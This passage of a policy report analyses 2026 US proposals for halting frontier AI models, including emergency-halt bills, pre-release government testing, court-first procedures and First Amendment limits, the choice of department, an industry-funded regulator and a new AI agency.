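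The bill covers a system only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. If a company offers the system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Taken literally, the revenue test excludes a new model, which has had no time to earn anything, so the bill mainly gives Homeland Security the power to withdraw established products. In the days after Fable 5's release, the department could not have used the bill against it unless the rules counted revenue from earlier versions.

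To be covered by Lieu and Moran's bill, an incident also has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it probably would not have covered the breach, which began in an internal test.

Requiring a shutdown switch seems sensible for systems that run factories or networks, where shutting down without preparation could itself cause harm. The requirement adds less for a hosted chatbot, which a company can already take offline quickly. A developer that releases open weights can't keep such a switch.

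Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass the bill before the end of the session. He will have more influence in January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. As of November 26, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

### Reviews before release by the NSA and Energy

The American AI Security Act would make developers wait for a government test, which neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act does. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would examine each covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical,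 biological or radiological weapons. The agency's classified test under the June executive order measures only cyber abilities.

The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed the deadline. Similarly, under the US drug law of 1938, an application took effect after 60 days if the FDA did nothing. That default protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by falling behind. The NSA could restart the review period, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, only if Commerce's rules allowed it.

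Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, since testing whether a model helps with a nuclear or biological weapon may reveal secrets. But the government has little more capacity than private testers, unless Congress pays for more staff.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department would look for signs that a model could escape human control, serve as a weapon for an enemy or threaten critical infrastructure. It could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully deploy its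 model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The ban applies only to developers that don't take part or that withhold information. The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company could cooperate fully and still release a model that did badly in testing. The Department of Energy would have about a year to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so the government would have access to models before it had decided how to use the results.

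That order may be reasonable, since nobody yet has a reliable pass mark for a frontier model. But if the first test found something alarming, the government would have to rely on some other law or on persuasion.

### Anthropic's proposal to go to court first

In October, Anthropic proposed a different design. Its draft would require Commerce to ask a federal court in Washington for an order to halt a model.

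Anthropic has an obvious interest in this proposal, because making the government persuade a judge first would protect the company from another letter like the one it received in June. The rule would also suit large developers better than small ones, because litigation against the government is expensive. These are reasons to ask who would be harmed by a mistake, though they don't make the proposal a bad one.

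Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that has done nothing wrong can lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considers the evidence. If a court must issue the order instead, the public faces the danger while the judge decides. Officials also have a higher burden of proof in that case, because the judge has to believe that the order is justified, whereas a judge who reviews an order afterwards asks only whether the department's reasons were rational. Officials with a plausible but thin case would therefore often win under the FRONTIER Act and lose if they needed a court to issue the order.

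US law uses both methods, sometimes within one department. The Labor Department's mine inspectors can order miners out of an area immediately if they find an imminent danger. If the department's inspectors find one in a factory, the department has to ask a judge to close it. It rarely needs to, because most employers remove the hazard when an inspector points it out.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment gives the strongest legal reason for involving a judge early. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens, than to punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court promptly and prove the case there, and that any ban before the ruling must be brief. In 1971 the Court applied similar limits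 to customs seizures of obscene material, requiring the government to start a court case within 14 days and get a decision within another 60.

The Cato Institute argues that the government should have to go to a judge before halting a model, and *Freedman* supports this argument. If a model counts as speech, the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders look vulnerable because they could last 45 days and the developer would have to sue. The bill's exception for constitutional claims would let a developer challenge the whole procedure at once, but it is less clear that the developer could challenge a particular order.

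Whether a model is speech is unsettled. Its developer makes editorial choices, and users read its answers much as they read a book. In the 1990s, the appeals judges who ruled for Daniel Bernstein treated a program's source code as expression, but their decision was later withdrawn. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network is also taking an action, even if it produces words in the process.

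The Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025 gives some support to both sides. The Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, because Congress was worried about data collection rather than particular opinions. A halt based on a model's hacking ability could rest on similar reasoning. But an emergency order against a model would take effect before a court ruled on it, while the TikTok law gave the owner 270 days to comply and the Court ruled before the ban took effect.

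A halt that blocked only a specified dangerous ability and went before a judge within days would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that took a whole chatbot offline for six weeks. The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders but doesn't require them.

### Can courts act fast enough?

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. An order issued that way lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. This weakens the complaint that judges are too slow for the court-first design, though critics also say that judges know too little about AI.

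On June 15, 1971, the government asked a judge to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the judge issued a temporary order that day. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper on June 30. The dispute went through two levels of appeal in 15 days, less time than Commerce took to clear Fable 5. Courts rarely move that fast, but they would probably give similar attention to a halt on a leading AI model.

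Expertise is a more serious problem. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Scientists gave the judge conflicting accounts of how much the article would help a country that wanted one. He blocked publication in March, partly because wrongly allowing it could be irreversible. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

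A judge asked to halt an AI model could face the same disagreement among experts, and might also side with the government out of caution. If so, requiring the government to go to court first would protect developers less than Anthropic hopes. Judges can appoint their own experts, but many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the developers. A published evaluation from a body such as CAISI would help more, because both sides could argue about the same tests.

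Even one day may be too long for open weights, since thousands of people could download them before a judge has read the papers. Surveillance law offers a possible compromise. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve national-security wiretaps without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule would let Commerce halt a model immediately but require the department to ask a judge within a week to continue the halt. A developer would lose at most a few days of sales to an unsupported order, and the government would have to start the case, as *Freedman* requires. This seems better than either the FRONTIER Act's 45 days or requiring a court order before every halt.

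### Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security

Commerce is the usual choice because it knows the industry and houses CAISI, which already has testing agreements with the leading American developers. In the previous Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* would have put an AI Safety Review Office in the department. But Commerce also promotes American AI exports, and the FRONTIER Act does not use CAISI. Without a link to CAISI, the official with the power to halt releases could ignore the testing centre that is Commerce's main qualification.

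The Department of Energy has better facilities for the most secret tests. Its laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest computers and employ thousands of people with security clearances. In 2025 its nuclear security agency worked with Anthropic on a filter that spots dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. A commercial tester could hardly have done this work, because it would not be allowed to know which answers were dangerous.

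The Energy Department has its own conflict of interest, though. Since November 2025 it has run the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and has signed agreements with leading developers for it. The department would be judging companies whose models its scientists want to use. Its laboratories also have little experience of consumer products, so they might be much better at finding a dangerous ability than at estimating the harm a halt would cause.

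Homeland Security has the most experience giving urgent orders about computers. In December 2020 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, told civilian federal agencies to disconnect a widely used SolarWinds network program after hackers had hidden malicious code in it. In 2021 the department imposed emergency security rules on pipeline companies after a ransomware attack. Those powers cover government networks and certain transport companies, so the department would still need a new law to halt a commercial AI model. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA next year, but most of that would have to fund its existing work.

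The NSA could find dangers that CAISI would miss, but its secrecy might prevent it from telling the developer or a court much about them.

The bills may choose different departments partly because of how Congress divides work among its committees. A bill that gives power to Homeland Security goes mainly to the Homeland Security Committee, while one about Commerce goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. A bill that combined Energy's laboratories with Commerce's lawyers and Homeland Security's incident teams might work better, but it would have to get through the committees for all three departments.

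Dividing the work could solve part of the expertise problem without moving the halt power. Commerce could issue the orders while Energy tested models for weapons risks and CISA tested them for risks of attacks on infrastructure. The president can dismiss the secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, so none would be more politically independent than the others, and court review matters more than the choice among them.

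### States and the next Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

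The SAFE AI Act may join these bills. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office announced plans for it on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would include "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but the announcement doesn't specify which official would hold that authority. The sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, are still consulting experts and committees on the text.

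The sponsors differ on how much state law to override. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would displace only weaker state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, and the SAFE AI Act would let states go further.

California may test those limits first. A November proposal would let the state issue its own emergency orders. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. The state's current frontier law, passed in 2025, relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so they would find a state order hard to ignore.

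Even in its original form, the FRONTIER Act might not prevent states from ordering emergency halts. Its list of subjects that states may not regulate doesn't include them, and it bars only other federal officials from halting a model for imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could still argue that a state order conflicts with the federal system, and it would have a fair case if Commerce had reviewed the same model and decided to leave it on sale. Unless Congress settles the question in the bill's text, a company could satisfy federal regulators and still have to take its model offline in California.

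## Proposals for a new AI agency

Two 2026 proposals would give a new body power over AI releases. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body that AI companies would fund and the government would supervise. Supporters of a new agency usually expect it to be more politically independent than a department like Commerce and to know more about AI. The Supreme Court has made that independence very hard to provide. Expertise seems to depend mostly on money and hiring rules, which Congress could also change for an existing regulator.

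### From a self-driving car to licences for chatbots

In his 2017 law-review article *An FDA For Algorithms*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits could not cope with complex algorithms. He wanted an agency designed like the FDA to approve certain classes of algorithm before sale, and he thought the job required expert judgment and political independence. His 2016 essay of the same name, an early one on the subject, opened with an accident on February 14 of that year, when a Google self-driving car hit a bus in California and Google's engineers weren't sure how far the car was to blame.

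In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for the US lead in AI. By September 2026 he was again among the executives calling for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though oversight can be much weaker than licensing.

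Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who led the 2023 hearing, published a framework that September. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent oversight body, whose staff would have followed strict conflict-of-interest rules. The senators' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would instead have the Energy Department test advanced models. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include a new agency.

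The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that an approval agency could distract from regulators' existing enforcement powers. The Trump administration also prefers existing regulators. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles in early September 2026 that advise against creating new bodies just for AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had halted Claude Fable 5 less than three months earlier, was a co-host.

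### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that a company would need the new department's permission to develop or distribute an advanced AI system, and its approval to deploy one. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. None of the bills that rely on existing departments combines full approval before release with such broad powers afterwards.

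The bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the secretary would adjust this threshold every year. The EU uses the same threshold to identify its most closely regulated models. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times as high, so the new department would probably have many more models to examine than Commerce would under that act.

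Companies would have to stop developing the covered systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, they could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Read literally, the ban would also prevent a company from retraining a model already on sale to fix a dangerous flaw, so any such law would need an exception for safety repairs.

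The pause would also give politicians control over when it ends. A president who wanted to end it could quickly fill the department with people who would approve almost anything, and a Senate majority that wanted it to continue could refuse to confirm the department's leaders. The "fully staffed" condition would also be hard to meet, because large federal agencies nearly always have vacancies.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors have defined that term differently over time. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary written before they introduced the bill, included systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to systems that exceed human abilities across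 most domains. Today's best models arguably meet the earlier definition, in which case a ban based on it would cover products already in use. Both definitions also include systems able to disempower humanity, but there is no accepted test for that ability.

Company decision-makers who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its permission to operate and its intellectual property, so it could hardly treat the penalties as a business expense, as it might treat an EU fine of 3 percent of turnover. But the threat of prison would make executives avoid anything that an unclear rule might prohibit, including some research that could make models safer.

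The bill was still in committee in the autumn, and the Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the new Democratic majority to take up the bill's main measures on its first day. President Trump could still veto the bill.

The president can fire a cabinet secretary at will, so the department would have no more political independence than Commerce. Casar complains that Trump wants to encourage superintelligence, yet if the bill became law during Trump's term, Trump would nominate the department's first secretary. A board of outside experts would advise the department and might make ignoring a danger embarrassing, but it couldn't stop a release.

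### What remains of political independence

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld for-cause removal rules, which once kept presidents from dismissing commissioners at will. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in 1933 over policy disagreements. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the salary he would have earned. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so Congress could limit the president's power to remove its members.

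President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the same commission in March 2025. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, holding that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Court's test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." An agency that orders a company to withdraw an AI model meets that test.

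An AI commission could lose members as the Consumer Product Safety Commission has. Congress designed that commission, which can order recalls of dangerous goods, to have members from both parties. Texas Standard lists it among the agencies where Trump fired the Democratic members, and by September 2025 only one commissioner remained. A rule requiring votes from both parties would have stopped the commission from acting but would not have made it independent.

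Congress tried even harder to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which it created in 2010 after the financial crisis. The director had a five-year term and could be fired only for cause, and the bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve, so Congress didn't have to approve it each year. The Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020. It upheld the funding in 2024, but steady funding didn't prevent an acting director whom Trump had chosen from telling the staff to stop nearly all work in February 2025. Congress nearly halved the funding limit that July.

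In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under an agency head, from being fired without cause. Congress could therefore create a chief scientist, appointed by the agency head and removable only for cause, to decide how dangerous a model is. The agency head would still sign any order to halt it. A court might accept this because the scientist would only make findings, and the president could fire the agency head, who would use the government's power. Commerce could also have such a scientist, so the arrangement does not require a new agency.

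### A regulator paid for by the industry

The president can't directly dismiss people who work for a private body. Hassabis models his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, pay its fees and follow its rules, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Members can then challenge the SEC's decision in court.

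Lawfare, a legal publication, traces the idea from an April 2026 proposal to a June plan by Google and a July 14 essay by Hassabis. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported on July 17 that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and Lawfare describes the proposed body as an independent regulator for frontier AI.

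The body Hassabis proposes would write tests for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. This voluntary arrangement resembles what CAISI already does and would not let anyone stop a release. Congress would have to make membership compulsory and attach consequences to a failed test before the body could work like FINRA.

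Congress can't give a private body the power to halt models without government supervision. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission made the decision. A private body can therefore help regulate an industry if a government agency supervises it and has the final say.

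In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this principle to FINRA, which was trying to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would take effect before the SEC reviewed the decision. The court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine without that review, because the firm could go out of business before any government official had considered the case.

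A halt on a frontier model raises the same difficulty, because the developer could lose most of its seven or so weeks in the lead while the supervising agency studied the private body's decision. The agency would probably have to confirm an emergency halt before it took effect for the halt to hold up in court. It could do so in hours if it had people who understood the tests. The SEC employs mainly lawyers, accountants and economists, so it would have to hire its own testers if it supervised the AI body as well as FINRA.

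Legal disputes over the body could also last for years. In 2020, Congress set up a private authority to regulate horse racing under the FTC's supervision. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the authority could enforce its own rules, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider.

A private body that gained more power might lose its protection from the president. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies, is legally a non-profit corporation, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government and struck down the limits on dismissing its members. An AI body that only gave advice could more easily stay independent of the president, but a presidential appointee would then decide whether to act on its advice.

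An AI body would find it harder to stay independent of the industry than FINRA does, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If the five largest AI developers equally shared a budget of $100 million a year, the top estimate of what CAISI needs, each would pay $20 million. If membership were voluntary, any of them could remove a fifth of the budget by leaving. Compulsory fees would prevent that, but the five companies could still negotiate over the body's methods and deadlines, as drug companies do with the FDA.

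A membership body would also have trouble with foreign developers. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support for Hassabis' idea in a July newsletter that also covered the surprise release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot. Congress could bar non-members from selling access to their models in the United States, but Americans could still download open weights from abroad.

### What splitting the Atomic Energy Commission achieved

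A new agency could more easily be independent of officials who promote AI, which is part of the Commerce Department's job. US nuclear power had a similar arrangement from 1954, when Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to both encourage a civilian nuclear industry and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the commission of playing down safety doubts, including some from its own experts about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

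Congress abolished the AEC in a law that President Ford signed in October 1974. Regulation went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC started work in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff and rules.

In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down after discovering an error in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. No earthquake had damaged the reactors, but the NRC was willing to impose large costs for safety, and utilities had to buy replacement power. Unlike its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power. It therefore had less reason to hesitate, though the order doesn't prove that its predecessor would have acted differently.

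Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and the operators had misread what was happening. Much the same had happened at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the NRC had not properly warned other operators. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the agency paid too much attention to licensing plants and too little to whether they were run safely. Congress had changed the agency's mission in 1974 but had moved most of the same people, rules and habits into it. A new AI agency would avoid that by hiring new people, but it would take longer to start work.

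Critics on the other side say that the NRC became too cautious once it no longer had to care whether the industry grew. The first reactor whose construction application was originally filed with the NRC entered service in 2023. The NRC is only partly responsible for this delay, because orders for new plants had already collapsed in the 1970s as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose. Still, officials who get no credit for useful products have less reason to approve them. An AI agency whose only mission is safety might similarly overestimate p and give too little weight to c, the daily cost of a halt.

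The split did not permanently protect the NRC from the White House. In May 2025 Trump ordered the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners.

### Would AI specialists join?

Ordinary federal pay scales stop at a little under $200,000 a year. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Congress can exempt an agency from the pay scales, as it did with the CFPB and the SEC, but it would not approve salaries anywhere near OpenAI's. A private body could pay more than a federal agency, as FINRA has done by paying its chief executive over $3 million a year.

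The UK AI Security Institute hired specialists without matching AI companies' pay. When the investor Ian Hogarth took over its predecessor in June 2023, the responsible government department had one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI. The institute had more than 20 technical researchers by February 2024 and over 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was a former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researcher. The institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, roughly the US federal pay ceiling when converted to dollars.

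The UK's AI Security Institute had other advantages in recruiting specialists. The government gave the original team £100 million, the prime minister took a personal interest, researchers could test unreleased models, and Google DeepMind's London headquarters was nearby. But the institute has always been part of a government department, so its fast growth is not evidence that specialists prefer a separate agency. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of a department, but it has about a tenth of the institute's funding and recruited far fewer specialists. The EU's AI Office, also a new unit in an existing body, recruited much more slowly than the institute under rigid pay scales.

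Some American specialists might also accept lower pay for work they consider important. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Endorsing a bill is easier than leaving a well-paid job to carry it out, but their support suggests that a department with serious powers would attract some applicants from the leading laboratories.

Ethics rules could then limit the work those recruits did. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so a researcher with shares in Anthropic would have to sell them or avoid the company's cases, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell. New officials also generally have to avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, these rules could keep the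 people who know a model best from examining it. A private body could write looser rules, but courts and the public would have more reason to doubt its findings, and its testers would still need security clearances for the most secret work.

### How long a new agency takes to start

New regulators have opened within months when they inherited staff and rules. The times below run from the day the law was signed to the day the regulator began its main work.

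| Body | Law signed | Began work | Time | What it started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 1974 | January 1975 | 100 days | The AEC's regulatory staff and rules |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | October 1972 | May 1973 | 6½ months | Staff and laws from the FDA and other agencies |
| Accounting oversight board | July 2002 | April 2003 | 9 months | New staff, under SEC supervision |
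| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months | Powers and some staff from existing regulators |
| Horse-racing authority | December 2020 | July 2022 | 18 months | New staff, under FTC supervision |

The start date for the horse-racing authority refers to its safety rules for tracks. Its anti-doping programme took another eleven months.

A new agency can also open before it is able to use all its powers. The CFPB opened without a director because Republican senators had promised to block any nominee unless Congress first weakened the bureau, and without a director it could not use its new powers over lenders that weren't banks. President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 while the Senate was away. The bureau announced its first public enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, that July, almost two years after Congress passed the law creating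 the bureau. The Senate didn't confirm Cordray until July 2013, three years after the law passed. An AI agency could wait just as long for a leader, since a Democratic Senate would have to confirm Trump's nominee.

A new AI agency would inherit few staff and almost no established rules. It could start with CAISI's roughly 30 employees, but it would still have to write procedures, build secure testing facilities and decide what evidence justifies a halt. The closest cases suggest that it would open about a year after Congress passed a law and issue its first carefully supported order about two years after. If the law passed in July 2027, that order might come in mid-2029. If a new model took the lead every seven weeks, about 15 would have done so in that time.

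Two years may be too long to go without anyone able to halt frontier models. Congress avoided a similar gap with the CFPB by keeping the existing regulators in charge of consumer protection until the bureau opened. It could avoid one for AI by giving Commerce temporary authority with a fixed end date. That arrangement could become permanent, however, if the new agency never gets a confirmed head or enough money.

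The Sanders–Casar bill addresses the gap by halting development until the department is ready, which makes slow recruitment very expensive. If the pause cost the industry a hypothetical $100 million a day, a one-year pause would cost $36.5 billion. If that pause had a 1 percent chance of averting a disaster, the disaster would have to cause more than $3.65 trillion in harm for the pause to be worth it. A three-year pause, the time the CFPB took to get a confirmed director, would raise that threshold to about $11 trillion.

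Sanders and Casar think that AI could kill countless people, so even $11 trillion may seem small to them by comparison. That comparison assumes the pause would prevent the disaster rather than delay it or move it abroad. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American pause could begin before other countries accepted one.
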